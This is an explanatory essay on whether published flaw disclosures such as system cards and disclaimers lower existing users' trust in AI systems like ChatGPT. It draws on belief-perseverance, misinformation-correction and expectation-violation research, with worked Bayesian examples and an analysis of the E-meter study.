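# Does disclosing known flaws in an AI system lower trust among people who already use it?

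## Disclosed flaws, trust, and what users already believe

Companies that build AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude publish some of their systems' known flaws in technical reports, on help pages and in on-screen warnings. They do this partly so that people will rely on the systems where they work well and check them where they don't. But many people who might read these disclosures have used the system for months and already have a view of it. Findings from psychology and from human–computer interaction research point to opposite predictions about how disclosing a flaw changes these users' trust.

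A teacher might use ChatGPT for a year to plan lessons, draft letters to parents, and occasionally ask whether a machine wrote a pupil's essay. Most of the answers are good, or look good. Then she reads in OpenAI's help page *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* that ChatGPT can't reliably tell whether a text is AI-generated and may make up an answer when asked. Reading this may change her view of ChatGPT, even though ChatGPT itself hasn't changed.

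She finds out when a lesson plan is bad, because it fails in front of thirty children. But she may never find out that a verdict on an essay was wrong, because a pupil who denies using AI could be lying or telling the truth. After a year of use, she therefore has plenty of evidence about lesson plans and almost none about essays, though it may not feel that way to her.

### Cards, limitations sections and disclaimers

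A system card is a developer's published report on a deployed AI system, covering its tests, risks, safeguards and known failures. OpenAI describes its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) as a detailed report of its work to understand and reduce the models' safety risks before release.

The model card is older and much shorter. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that developers release every machine-learning model with one or two pages on its intended uses and its measured performance for different groups of people, ending with caveats and recommendations. Warning labels on food and toys partly inspired the entry on unsuitable uses. In *Blueprints of Trust*, Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025) use a common comparison to explain the difference between the two cards: the model is like an engine, and the system, which includes the interface, filters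 and connected tools, is like the whole car. The teacher uses the whole system, so a flaw in the model matters to her only if the other parts don't block or correct it.

The limitations section of a card or help page describes what the system does badly. Sidhpurwala and colleagues consider it perhaps the most useful part for a business adopting the system, because the business can respond to a known weakness by adding a filter or having an employee check the output. A person using a chatbot alone has fewer options, and can mostly just change which answers she believes and which she checks.

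A disclaimer is a short general warning inside the product, such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info", as quoted in Inside Telecom's *How to Correct ChatGPT When It's Wrong*. It applies equally to every answer, so it can't help users decide which ones to check. OpenAI is more specific in *A family guide to help teens use AI responsibly*, where it warns that hallucinations (confident answers with no basis in verified information) are more likely when a question is ambiguous, when the details are very complex or specific, or when the answer depends on recent events.

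All of these notices reach someone who already has a working model, which researchers also call a "mental model": her own idea of how the system works and when she can rely on it. The teacher might believe that the system has read nearly everything, so it must be able to recognise machine-written prose. Hardly anyone writes down or tests such a belief, but the help page still has to change it.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

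Trust here means a user's willingness to depend on a system, an attitude that researchers usually measure by questionnaire. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, use a standard engineering definition of trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is what the user does, such as accepting an answer without checking it. It often rises and falls with trust, but it can also depend on how busy or cautious the user is, so a busy person may accept answers she doesn't much trust.

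Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, measured both how much people said they trusted an automated system and how often they relied on it. In a simulated surveillance job, 130 people each completed 100 ten-second rounds, steering a drifting circle towards a target while an automated detector reported whether drone photographs contained a threat. The detector was right between 62% and 70% of the time, depending on the group. Participants could accept its result or switch screens and check the photographs themselves, which took time away from steering. After every round they rated their trust on a sliding scale. The 25 people with persistently low trust accepted the detector's result unchecked in 18% of rounds, compared with 42% in the largest group.

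Despite all that checking, their scores for detecting threats weren't significantly better than the largest group's, and their total scores were lower (963 points against 1,082, out of a possible 1,500) because their steering suffered. Since distrust can also hurt performance, researchers care less about the level of trust than about calibration, which is how closely trust or reliance matches the system's real performance on the task at hand. The teacher is well calibrated if she relies on ChatGPT's lesson plans about as much as they deserve and ignores its verdicts on essays.

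Trust in the system also differs from trust in its maker, and a disclosure is evidence about both. For instance, Anthropic (2026) reports on its Transparency Hub that Claude Sonnet 5.5, tested on factual questions without internet access, gave more correct answers than the earlier Sonnet 5 but also slightly more wrong ones. A reader could become a little more wary of the model's facts and rather more confident in the company. Another reader could conclude that the company knowingly sells a flawed product. A survey item like "I trust Claude" doesn't separate these reactions. The two kinds of trust also interact, since someone who doubts the maker's honesty has reason to doubt its published error rates.

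### Two predictions and one confusing word

One prediction is that the teacher's trust will barely change, because of belief perseverance, the tendency to keep a belief after the evidence that produced it has been discredited. In the classic debriefing experiments, people kept believing what a test score had implied about them even after the experimenter told them the score was invented. If beliefs can survive that, a paragraph on a help page seems unlikely to lower trust much after a year of satisfactory answers.

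The opposite prediction is that her trust will drop, perhaps sharply. Expectation violation is the gap between what a user expected of a system and what it did or was shown to do. On this view, a long history of good experiences makes the drop worse because it raised her expectations. Google PAIR, the company's research group on people and AI, warns designers in its guidebook that a mismatch between users' mental models and the product can lead to frustration, misuse and abandonment of the product. Users of the E-meter, a program that estimated the mood of people's writing, had a milder reaction when seeing its workings unsettled their simple ideas of how it operated.

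The two predictions could easily hold for different users, or for the same user on different measures, but they can't both hold for the same user on the same measure at the same time. The teacher, for example, might still describe ChatGPT as trustworthy but stop asking it about essays.

The word "backfire" has two opposite meanings in this literature. In research on debunking, a correction backfires when it strengthens the belief it was meant to correct. The belief at issue here is that the system is reliable, so disclosing a flaw would backfire if it raised trust in the system. Writers on transparency usually mean the reverse, that trust fell after a company disclosed a flaw. Below, "backfire" has only the debunking sense, which is stricter, and does not refer to a loss of trust.

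### What an unbiased reader would do

A simple calculation can estimate how large a reaction should be, which we need to know before calling one too small or too large. The numbers here are invented, except for the error rate, which is loosely based on a published figure. Free Press Journal's *Use ChatGPT as second opinion not primary source* reported that GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, answered wrongly about 10% of the time. Both the figure and the model are old, but the figure is convenient for this example.

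Suppose, then, that a system gets 10% of its answers wrong and that a user notices half of the errors. Over 200 answers it makes 20 errors, she catches 10, and 190 answers look right to her. Suppose too that she began with no opinion at all, so that every accuracy from 0% to 100% seemed equally likely. Statisticians call this a uniform prior, and in the arithmetic it has the same effect as having already seen one right answer and one wrong one. Her best estimate of the system's accuracy is then

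(1 + answers that looked right) / (2 + all answers) = 191/202,

or about 95%.

Now the developer discloses an error rate of 10%, based on 1,000 tests relevant to her use. If she weights each test the same as one of her own answers, she adds 900 successes and 100 failures to her tally, and her estimate becomes 1091/1202, about 91%. The same disclosure can reach a newcomer with no experience, or a disappointed user who saw only 160 good answers in 200. The last column of the table shows the result if the reader counts the 1,000 tests as only 50 answers of her own (45 right and 5 wrong).

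| Reader | Estimate before | After, tests at full weight | After, tests at the weight of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied user (190 of 200 looked right) | 94.6% | 90.8% | 93.7% |
| Newcomer (no experience) | 50.0% | 89.9% | 88.5% |
| Disappointed user (160 of 200 looked right) | 79.7% | 88.3% | 81.7% |

The three readers saw the same notice and applied the same rule without bias, but trust fell in one and rose in the other two. The rises happened because a 10% error rate is good news to someone who expected 20%, so they aren't a backfire effect in the sense used in debunking research.

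The satisfied user's estimate of the system's accuracy falls because of the ten errors she missed. Had she known that she catches only half of the errors, she would have doubled her count and estimated the accuracy at about 90% from the start. The disclosure would then have raised her estimate by less than a point. Published tests can show experienced users how many mistakes looked fine at the time, which they wouldn't learn from another year of ordinary use.

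The disappointed user counted 40 errors in 200 answers, which bad luck alone would almost never produce if the system erred on 10% of his questions. He may be marking good answers as wrong because they surprise him, in which case the published figure should raise his trust. Or he may ask harder questions than the testers did. Then his own 80% is a better guide than the tests, and raising his estimate to 88% would leave him trusting the system too much.

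So a change in trust, up or down, does not by itself show whether disclosure worked. The satisfied user's trust fell from almost five points above the system's true accuracy to within one point of it, so her calibration improved. Average trust can be even more misleading. In a population split evenly between satisfied and disappointed users, it would rise from about 87% to just under 90%, and a developer looking only at that figure would not see that half of its users trusted the product less. With enough satisfied users, the average would fall instead, and someone would probably mistake that for evidence that transparency had backfired.

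### Why the right size is hard to pin down

The full-weight column depends on the reader taking 1,000 of somebody else's tests as seriously as 1,000 answers of her own. Often she shouldn't. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company warns that it built several of its safety tests around deliberately difficult cases, and that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. For its test of factual accuracy it used conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged errors, and it expects far higher error rates on these than in everyday traffic. A reader who discounts such numbers is following the developer's own advice. (Strictly, a hard test calls for adjusting the rate as well as the weight, but she has no way of knowing by how much.)

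At a weight of 50, the satisfied user's estimate falls only from 94.6% to 93.7%. A questionnaire could not distinguish that change from belief perseverance, so finding that trust hardly moved does not by itself show a bias. An experimenter would also need to know how relevant the participants thought the disclosed tests were, and whether they were right. The newcomer's case is much less ambiguous. Even at a weight of 50, the disclosure moves her estimate from 50% to 88%, because she has no experience with the system to weigh against it. Results from first-time users may therefore be a poor guide to how people respond after a year of use.

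Some of an experienced user's reluctance to change their mind is reasonable, because they have a year of evidence. One more visible error would lower a satisfied user's estimate of the system's accuracy by about half a percentage point, whereas an error in the very first answer should lower a newcomer's estimate from 50% to 33%. The classic belief perseverance experiments differ because the experimenters removed the whole basis for the belief, while a disclosed error rate still leaves most of the user's good answers as evidence.

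Users can also lose too much trust, and this error is easier to recognise. Guo and Yang modelled trust with the same kind of tally, but let each person weight successes and failures differently. When they fitted the model to 39 people working with simulated drones, failures generally carried more weight than successes. Suppose the satisfied user counts every failure twice. Her trust starts at about 90% and falls to about 83% after the disclosure, well below the system's real accuracy. That would be a true overreaction, and the common tendency to give failures more weight is enough to produce it.

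In the detector experiment, Chung and Yang classed 91 of the 130 participants as "Bayesian decision makers", meaning that a model like the tally tracked their ratings closely. Another 25 had persistently low trust, and the remaining 14 had ratings that swung too widely for the model to track. The Bayesian group's trust moved in an orderly way as successes and failures came in, but it could still end up at the wrong level. On the average figures for this group, starting attitudes carried about as much weight as 170 rounds of evidence, so real newcomers are far less open-minded than the one in the table. Participants also saw each success and failure for themselves, within seconds, rather than reading about them in a report.

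Finally, the help page told the teacher about errors on one kind of question, not a general error rate. Suppose a twentieth of her requests ask who wrote an essay, and after reading the page she cuts her trust in those answers from 95% to 50% but trusts the rest as before. Her average trust in ChatGPT falls by just over two percentage points. A general questionnaire might miss that drop, even though the notice had its intended effect.

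In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) asked 418 people in the UK to judge an AI system's readings of 15 skin lesions. The researchers told one group that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could change the system's reading a great deal. That group rated individual readings differently from the group given the least information. On a general trust questionnaire, the two groups looked the same once the researchers adjusted for pre-existing differences between people.

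## Why beliefs survive the loss of their evidence

The prediction that the teacher's trust will barely change comes mostly from experiments that didn't involve computers. Psychologists gave people false information, admitted that it was false, and measured how much of the resulting belief remained. Often much of it did, but some later experiments found that very little remained. AI users also differ from the people in these studies in ways that change what we should expect of them.

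### The debriefing experiments

Researchers who deceive participants normally explain the deception afterwards, in a debriefing. In *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975) tested whether the explanation undoes the deception. In two experiments, a total of 60 female high-school students and 144 female undergraduates tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, supposedly as a test of social sensitivity and empathy. Each then received a result that the experimenters had chosen at random in advance, regardless of how well she had done.

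Some participants then learned that their result was random, before predicting how well they would do on the task in future and rating their own ability. Someone who accepts that her score was random should give the same answers whichever score she got. The participants did accept this, according to a later summary in *Perseverance of Social Theories* (Anderson, Lepper and Ross, 1980). Even so, those first told they had succeeded expected to do better, and rated themselves higher, than those first told they had failed.

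Pride and hurt feelings can't be the whole explanation. In the second experiment, observers watched each participant receive the false result and then overheard the debriefing, and they too kept judging her by the discredited result. An AI user is in much the same position, since she is judging an ability that isn't her own.

Ross and colleagues also tried a second kind of debriefing. In the standard version, which they called "outcome" debriefing, participants learned only that their score was random. In "process" debriefing, the experimenter also described belief perseverance, explaining how a first impression can outlast the evidence for it and why that might be happening to the participant. This generally removed the mistaken self-perceptions. Both kinds of debriefing revealed that the score was fake, so the explanation of how it had affected participants' thinking apparently made the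 difference.

### Stories that outlast the evidence

Anderson and colleagues tested whether people also cling to general beliefs about the world, even ones based on very thin evidence. They gave Stanford students case studies of two firefighters, one successful and one not, along with each man's answers to five dilemmas that offered a risky choice and a cautious one. The successful firefighter took risks in the version some students read and was cautious in the version the others read. All the students then wrote a page explaining the link they had found between risk-taking and success.

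Two-thirds of these students then read that the experimenters had made up crucial parts of the case studies, had assigned the versions at random, and didn't know how risk-taking and success were really related. To measure how much of the belief remained, the experimenters asked all the students how often successful and unsuccessful firefighters would choose the risky option in five new dilemmas.

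That experiment had 70 participants, including a control group of ten who never saw the case studies. A second experiment, with 60 students, tested whether writing the explanation made a difference. The table gives the average answers. Each is the predicted percentage of risky choices by successful firefighters minus the predicted percentage by unsuccessful ones. The last column gives the difference between the averages for students who read opposite versions.

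| Group | Read that risk-takers succeed | Read that cautious men succeed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, explained, not debriefed | 41.8 | −10.9 | 52.7 |
| Experiment 1, explained, then debriefed | 31.7 | −5.5 | 37.2 |
| Experiment 2, no explanation, not debriefed | 42.1 | −38.5 | 80.6 |
| Experiment 2, explained, then debriefed | 37.1 | −30.5 | 67.6 |
| Experiment 2, no explanation, debriefed | 26.1 | −9.9 | 36.0 |

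A fully effective debriefing would have brought the gap to about zero, because the two sets of students differed only by chance. In the second experiment, debriefing removed a little over half of the gap among students who had written nothing, but only about a sixth among those who had written an explanation. These fractions are rough because each cell had ten students. Still, the effect of writing an explanation was statistically significant when the researchers combined all their measures.

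The students' explanations suggest why their beliefs survived. Students who had read about a successful risk-taker often described a brave firefighter rescuing people from a burning building while a timid colleague stood by. Those who had read the opposite version described a careful firefighter weighing the dangers while a reckless one plunged in. Both stories are plausible without any case studies. The students had come up with them on their own and still had them after the experimenters withdrew the case studies.

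Some students had restated what the two cases showed without giving a general reason. In the first experiment, these students held on to the belief less firmly than the others, but in the second the difference was small and not significant.

The students seem to have believed the debriefing. When the researchers interviewed them at the end, all of them could describe it accurately, and none suspected another trick. They thought it was irrelevant because the relationship they had found seemed obviously right. Several even worried, on the experimenters' behalf, that nobody could be persuaded of the opposite relationship, which other students in the same experiment had come to believe.

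Anderson and colleagues allowed that perseverance can be reasonable. A student who reads an invented case study may think for the first time about why boldness would help a firefighter, or remember a real example, and those thoughts keep some value after the case study is discredited. They also argued that someone whose belief has solid support from several sources should be slow to give it up. The error shows up only when the groups are compared, because chance led two sets of students to opposite conclusions that can't both be right.

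### How much survives a better debriefing

Later studies suggest that a well-designed debriefing can remove most of a false belief. Greenspan and Loftus (2021), in *What happens after debriefing?*, showed people a short video of a theft and then asked leading questions that included false details, such as a red jacket on a woman who had worn a grey one. In their first study, with 373 people, some still reported the false details roughly a week after an ordinary debriefing. Their second study, with 439 people, used a fuller debriefing that explained how memory errors arise. When it also named the false details, the effect of the misinformation disappeared.

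The experiment in *Unringing the bell* (2024) led people to believe in a past event that had never happened. Before the debriefing, 52% of participants believed in the event. About 7% did immediately afterwards, and 8% did three days later. False memories of the event were less common at first but declined more slowly, from 14% of participants before the debriefing to 11% immediately afterwards and 6% three days later.

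People can continue to remember an event for quite a while after they stop believing it happened. Greenspan and Loftus quote a participant from an earlier experiment who accepted that he had never been in a hot-air balloon as a child but could still picture the balloon. *Debriefing works* (2023), a study of fake news stories, found the same pattern a week after a detailed debriefing. People were more likely to "remember" the debunked stories than fake stories they had never seen before, yet they found the debunked ones less believable.

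False feedback about oneself may be harder to undo. In experiments for her dissertation, Miketta gave people negative feedback and then explained that it was false. They still left the laboratory with lower well-being and a more hostile view of other people's motives, and these effects lasted a day or longer. These are moods and attitudes more than beliefs about a fact, so the findings are weaker evidence of how people judge a product.

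Belief perseverance is also far from universal. Siebert and Siebert (2024), in *Enhancing misinformation correction*, exposed 876 people to misinformation about a real-life issue and then retracted it. They classed 364 (42%) as showing belief perseverance. An average over all 876 would describe neither those who kept the misinformed opinion nor those who dropped it.

### When people remember the correction and still use the error

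Researchers in the debriefing studies mostly ask people what they believe. Related experiments test whether people keep reasoning from a false claim after it has been corrected, a tendency psychologists call the continued influence effect. In the standard task, participants read a story about a warehouse fire in 10 to 15 short statements, shown one at a time. An early statement implies that carelessly stored flammable liquids caused the fire, and a later one corrects this. Participants then answer questions such as "what could have caused the explosions?"

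Many people who read the correction still mention the flammable liquids, even when they can recall the correction, according to the summary in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, and even when researchers have warned them that misinformation tends to linger. *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?* notes in its review of this work that people who read a correction rely on the false claim less than people who never see one, but often more than people who never saw the claim. Psychologists still treat the effect as established in 2026, for example in the eye-movement study *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*.

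A common explanation is that a bare retraction leaves the event unexplained. If readers learn that the liquids didn't cause the fire but aren't told what did, the liquids are still the only cause that comes to mind when they are asked for one. Giving people another cause should therefore work better than only retracting the first.

*Exploring factors that mitigate the continued influence of misinformation* describes a test of this with 172 people in four groups. The false detail involved a minivan, and the researchers counted how many of six answers mentioned it. The average was 1.29 when the correction offered no alternative and 0.72 when it did, a difference of roughly half a standard deviation. Correcting the detail directly, rather than leaving people to work out that it was wrong, had a larger effect, and people who received a direct correction averaged 0.56 mentions.

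Good evidence supports supplying an alternative explanation, but it shouldn't replace a plain statement of what was wrong. Greenspan and Loftus's result also supports including that statement, since their debriefing removed the effect only when it named the false details.

Conversation may help change a belief because it can address a person's particular reasons for holding it. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which a chatbot asked people why they believed a conspiracy theory and answered their reasons with counterevidence and other explanations. Belief fell substantially and stayed down. When researchers told the chatbot to persuade people without any counterevidence, the effect vanished.

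Nyhan (2021), in *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, cites meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, as evidence that corrections are moderately effective in general. He adds that their effects are weaker for real political issues, and may look larger than they are because journals prefer to publish positive results.

Nyhan is more worried about what happens after a correction. In April 2011 Barack Obama released his long-form birth certificate, and the share of Americans who believed he was born in the United States rose. By 2012 it had fallen back to its earlier level, although few political myths have been disproved so definitively. People had kept hearing the false claim from politicians and media they trusted, while most heard the correction only occasionally.

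### The rise and fall of the backfire effect

For about a decade, many people thought that correcting a false belief could strengthen it. The idea came largely from five experiments that Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler ran in 2005 and 2006 and published in 2010. Undergraduates read mock news articles in which a politician made a dubious claim, such as one about the war in Iraq, and some of the articles included a passage correcting it. In two of the five experiments, the correction strengthened the false belief among people already inclined to hold it.

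In the best-known case, Nyhan and Reifler found that conservative students believed more strongly in Iraq's weapons of mass destruction after reading that they had not existed. When the researchers tried again, conservatives as a whole no longer reacted this way, but those who considered Iraq the country's most important problem did. They concluded only that corrections may fail to reduce misperceptions and can sometimes increase them in the group most likely to hold them. News coverage presented the finding as a general rule about how people respond to facts.

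Other researchers then struggled to find the effect. In the largest attempt, Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,000 people. They chose issues on which a backfire seemed especially likely, but found none. In *Searching for the Backfire Effect*, Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer (2020) reviewed this and many other failed replications, some of which used the same items that had produced a backfire before. They concluded that the effect is not robust and might be a product of poor measurement.

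Their argument about measurement matters here because researchers who survey trust in AI can make the same mistake. Studies that measured a belief with a single question reported a backfire 37% of the time, compared with 8% for studies that used several questions. Answers to a single question are noisy, so someone who gives an unusually low answer the first time will tend to give a more typical one the second time, even if her opinion hasn't changed (regression to the mean).

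Suppose that users rate their trust in a chatbot from 0 to 10, that the average is 6, and that the question is unreliable, so answers on two occasions correlate at only 0.40. If answers are equally spread out on both occasions, we would expect people who first answered 3 to average 6 − 0.40 × (6 − 3) = 4.8 the next time, even without a disclosure. If a disclosure lowers everyone's trust by one point, they will average 3.8, and reading about a flaw will appear to have raised their trust. With a more reliable question, whose answers correlate at 0.85, they would average 2.45 after the disclosure, and the fall would be visible. A control group that answers twice without reading the disclosure would also show that the disclosure did not cause the rise.

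A second version of the backfire idea held that repeating a myth in order to deny it makes the myth more familiar and so more believable. Swire-Thompson and colleagues found little or no support for this either. They cite a meta-analysis of ten studies in which corrections worked about equally well whether or not they repeated the misconception. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* (2023) describes another failed attempt to replicate the effect, this time using vaccine myths and measures made up of several questions.

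Nyhan now considers backfire effects "extremely rare in practice". In his reassessment, he attributes the survival of false beliefs to other causes, including corrections whose effects fade or that never reach the people who need them, and political leaders who keep repeating false claims.

Researchers still use the word "backfire", sometimes in a looser sense. *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* (2026) reports several small "backfire" effects among people who watched short videos about manipulation techniques. Some became worse at recognising content that was not manipulative, and some became less confident that they could detect manipulation. None of these is a backfire effect in the strict sense, but they show that a general warning can make people suspicious of legitimate content.

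### A calculator that gives wrong answers

None of these experiments involved trust in a machine. The nearest classic case used pocket calculators. Experimenters gave mathematically capable teenagers and adults seven arithmetic problems and asked them to estimate each answer before working it out on a calculator. The experimenters had rigged the calculator to give increasingly wrong answers. For 252 × 1.2, for example, it displayed 452.4 instead of 302.4.

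About half of the participants went through all seven problems without questioning the calculator. They talked instead about what might be wrong with their own estimating.

It is reasonable for someone to blame herself rather than the calculator once or twice, but much harder to defend by the seventh problem. Suppose she thinks that one calculator in 10,000 is faulty and that her own estimate is badly off one time in 20. If a faulty calculator's answer is always far from her estimate, each large discrepancy multiplies the odds of a fault by 20. The odds are 1 in 500 after one discrepancy and 1 in 25 after two. She should be close to undecided after three, and about 94% sure that the calculator is broken after four. These numbers are invented, and someone who knows she is poor at estimating would need more discrepancies to reach the same confidence.

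People can be just as loyal to written instructions. In another series of experiments, participants worked through a manual containing a formula that overstated the volume of a sphere by 50%. They then measured a real sphere by filling it with water and pouring the water into a box. In the last experiment, 19 scientists with doctorates who worked at two major universities repeated the comparison with a larger sphere. All but one kept to the formula despite their measurements.

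In both cases people trusted an authority over their own observations. Someone reading about a flaw in ChatGPT usually faces the opposite conflict, because her own experience favors the system and the developer's written statement counts against it. We therefore can't infer from the calculator study whether she will believe the statement. The study does suggest that users miss some errors because they blame strange answers on their own misunderstanding.

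### What carries over to people who use AI

Unlike a debriefing, disclosing a flaw doesn't discredit the user's good experiences. The teacher's lessons really took place, and reading that ChatGPT can't identify AI-written essays doesn't make them any worse. They still show that ChatGPT is good at planning lessons, but she can no longer treat them as a sign that it is good at judging essays.

We therefore can't predict the teacher's overall trust from the best-known finding, that people change their minds too little. In the firefighter study, chance had created the gap, so any of it that remained was an error. We can't treat all of the teacher's remaining trust as an error, because some of her reluctance to change her mind is reasonable.

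Her belief about essays is more like the students' belief about firefighters. It rests on very little evidence and on an appealing story about how much the system has read, so here the perseverance research does predict that the belief will be hard to correct. If she reads only that ChatGPT can't tell whether AI wrote an essay, she still has the story, and she can reconcile the two by deciding that OpenAI is being overcautious or that the warning is about an older version. She might give up the story more easily if she also learned that having read a great deal of text doesn't give a system a record of who or what wrote a particular essay.

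Even so, the teacher should change her mind more than the students did. They learned that the experimenters didn't know how risk and success were related, so a student could keep his theory without contradicting anyone. OpenAI says the teacher's belief is wrong, so its disclosure is more like the corrections in the warehouse-fire task, which usually reduce people's reliance on a false claim but often don't eliminate it. This prediction assumes that she believes OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in her opinion of ChatGPT, although admitting a fault doesn't obviously serve that interest.

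The continued influence effect implies that the teacher may remember the limitation and still be swayed by ChatGPT's verdict, for example when it matches a suspicion she already has about a pupil. Asking users whether they have read about a flaw, or even whether they believe it exists, may therefore overstate how much their behaviour has changed. Researchers would have to observe how she judges later essays.

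The effect of a disclosure will probably also fade. Participants in the firefighter study received no more case studies after the debriefing, but the teacher keeps using ChatGPT every day, and most of its answers still look good to her. Her old impression can therefore recover without anyone repeating a false claim, as politicians did about Obama's birthplace. This is inferred from political beliefs, though, and the effect could fade at a quite different speed for a product.

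A true backfire looks very unlikely. Researchers struggled to produce one even on political issues that people cared about deeply, and most users presumably don't see a chatbot's accuracy as part of who they are. If average trust rises after a disclosure, researchers should rule out other explanations, such as noisy measurement, before calling it a backfire.

It is harder to say whether process debriefing would work for AI users. It would mean explaining to a user how her overconfidence arose. For instance, she could check the lesson plans but not the verdicts, and the success of the lesson plans made the verdicts feel reliable. Ross and colleagues tested process debriefing in conversation, on beliefs that were minutes old. A paragraph in a system card would have to change a habit formed over many months, with no experimenter there to make sure that anyone reads it.

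An experiment could test for perseverance in AI users by copying the firefighter design. Researchers would have newcomers watch an assistant answer a series of questions, with a coin toss deciding whether each person saw mostly right or mostly wrong answers. They would then reveal that they had rigged the answers and ask everyone how much they trusted the assistant. Any remaining difference between the two groups would be perseverance, but only after a few minutes of rigged experience. Researchers couldn't run the same test on the teacher's year with ChatGPT, because that experience was real.

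## When a revealed error undermines a working model

The claim that showing people a system's flaws hurts confidence most in those who already understand it comes from a study of a small program that guessed people's moods. In *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart* (2018), Springer and Whittaker showed some users how the program scored each word they wrote. They concluded that this can make people who already have a model of the system fixate on its flaws and lose confidence, while it helps people who have no such model. If the same is true of ChatGPT, a disclosure would damage the trust of users like the teacher.

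The conclusion rests on 12 students and 41 online workers, though, and experiments on grading, dating and hiring agree with only part of it.

### Surprise and the search for a reason

The theory of expectation violation originally described how people react to other people. In 1988 Judee Burgoon and Jerold Hale published a model of how we react when someone's nonverbal behaviour isn't what we expected. Joseph Walther, who has studied such reactions for many years, describes the usual pattern in Penn State's *To explain or not?*. People judge whoever surprised them, come to like that person either more or less, and then approach or avoid them.

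Kizilcec (2016), in *How Much Information?*, applied the idea to trust in algorithms and predicted that an unpleasant surprise would lower trust directly. It would also make people look for a reason, so they would read explanations they would otherwise skim. This second prediction comes from dual-process theories of persuasion, which separate careful reasoning from quick impressions. It implies that a user who got what she expected will hardly react to an explanation.

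Springer and Whittaker interpret their results using the rules of ordinary conversation, in which people explain themselves when something has gone wrong. An explanation nobody asked for is therefore odd, and may suggest a problem the listener hadn't noticed. On this account, even a contented user loses confidence when given one.

According to both accounts, disappointed users want a reason and can benefit from getting one. The accounts differ on contented users, who matter most here because someone who has kept using ChatGPT for a year is presumably fairly content with it.

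### A gauge for moods

The E-meter prompted each user to write at least 100 words about an emotional experience from the past week. A gauge on the page filled and turned green when the writing seemed positive, and emptied and turned red when it seemed negative. One version showed only the gauge. The other also highlighted individual words in green, orange or red to show how each had affected the gauge.

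The calculation was simple enough to display this way. Springer and Whittaker started with 6,249 short diary entries by 164 people who had also rated their moods, and picked the 600 words that best predicted the ratings. Each word had a fixed positive or negative weight, and the program combined the weights of whichever words appeared. It ignored context, so one user who wrote "I was not thrilled" saw it treat "thrilled" as very positive. Its estimates differed from people's own ratings by an average of 15.8 points on a scale of 0 to 100.

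Mood suits this kind of research because the user knows the right answer. For example, someone who has just written about a funeral knows how she felt.

In the first study, 12 students thought aloud as they used the E-meter and then answered an interviewer's questions. Six saw the highlighting while they typed. The other six saw only the gauge until the end, when they clicked a button labelled "How was this rating calculated?" to reveal the word scores. Of all the participants in the research, those six were the most like existing users, because they had time to form an idea of the program before they saw how it worked.

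Not all participants reacted the same way. Participant 10 had found the gauge inaccurate and untrustworthy, partly because it was impossible to interpret. After seeing the word scores, the student began to make excuses for the program, pointing out that it had rated a best friend's arrest too positively because of the words "my best friend". Participant 8 had assumed that the program calculated a ratio of positive to negative words. The highlighting didn't fit that theory, and the student said, "I had a solid theory before, but it's falling apart".

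Participant 8's theory was nearly right. The program did score words one at a time, but some counted for much more than others, and a single "angry" could cancel several mildly positive words. *Progressive Disclosure* (Springer and Whittaker, 2018) describes another student from the same interviews who was puzzled by the same mismatch, kept looking, and worked out that "upset" was outweighing the green words. So a person can replace their theory of how a program works with a better one without deciding that the program is bad.

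Other students lost confidence in the program when it correctly marked the word "I" as slightly negative. They thought the word should be neutral, but earlier research had linked frequent use of "I" to low mood, and the diary entries showed the same pattern.

### Two lines that cross

For the second study, Springer and Whittaker recruited 41 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and randomly assigned each to one version of the E-meter. Afterwards, users rated on seven-point scales how positive their writing was, how positive they thought the meter had rated it, and how accurate they found the meter. A user's expectation violation, V, is the difference between her own rating of the text and the rating she thought the meter gave it. If she rated her text strongly negative (1) but thought the meter rated it slightly negative (3), her V is 2.

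Among the 23 people who saw only the gauge, V almost completely determined how accurate they found the program (a correlation of −0.90). Among the 18 who also saw word scores, the correlation was a negligible −0.18. A single regression equation describes both groups:

perceived accuracy = 6.991 − 1.736V − 1.406T + 1.057VT

T is 1 for users who saw word scores and 0 for those who saw only the gauge. The equation is therefore 6.991 − 1.736V for gauge-only users and 5.585 − 0.679V for users who saw word scores. The second line starts lower but falls more slowly as V increases.

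| Expectation violation (V) | Gauge only | Gauge and word scores | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.99 | 5.59 | −1.41 |
| 1 | 5.26 | 4.91 | −0.35 |
| 2 | 3.52 | 4.23 | +0.71 |
| 3 | 1.78 | 3.55 | +1.77 |

The lines cross where the two terms containing T cancel, at V = 1.406 / 1.057, or about 1.33. Users who saw the word scores thought the program less accurate than gauge-only users did when V was below 1.33, and more accurate when it was above. In *What Are You Hiding?*, a short paper on the same 41 people, Springer and Whittaker (2018) describe this as transparency having "compressed" opinions of the program's accuracy.

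The published table contains a mistake, however. Dividing a coefficient by its standard error shows how strong the evidence for the coefficient is. For V, this gives −1.736 / 0.601, or −2.9, which with 41 people means a p-value of about 0.006, but the table lists a p-value below 0.0001. For T, it gives −1.406 / 0.198, or −7.1, which means a p-value far below 0.0001, but the table lists 0.007.

Both p-values are correct if the two coefficients are swapped, making V's −1.406 and T's −1.736. This is only an inference, and Springer's (2019) doctoral dissertation, *Accurate, Fair, and Explainable*, reprints the table unchanged. With the coefficients swapped, the lines cross at about 1.64 instead of 1.33. Because V is always a whole number, the pattern stays the same, and the word scores still go with lower ratings when V is 0 or 1 and higher ratings when V is 2 or more.

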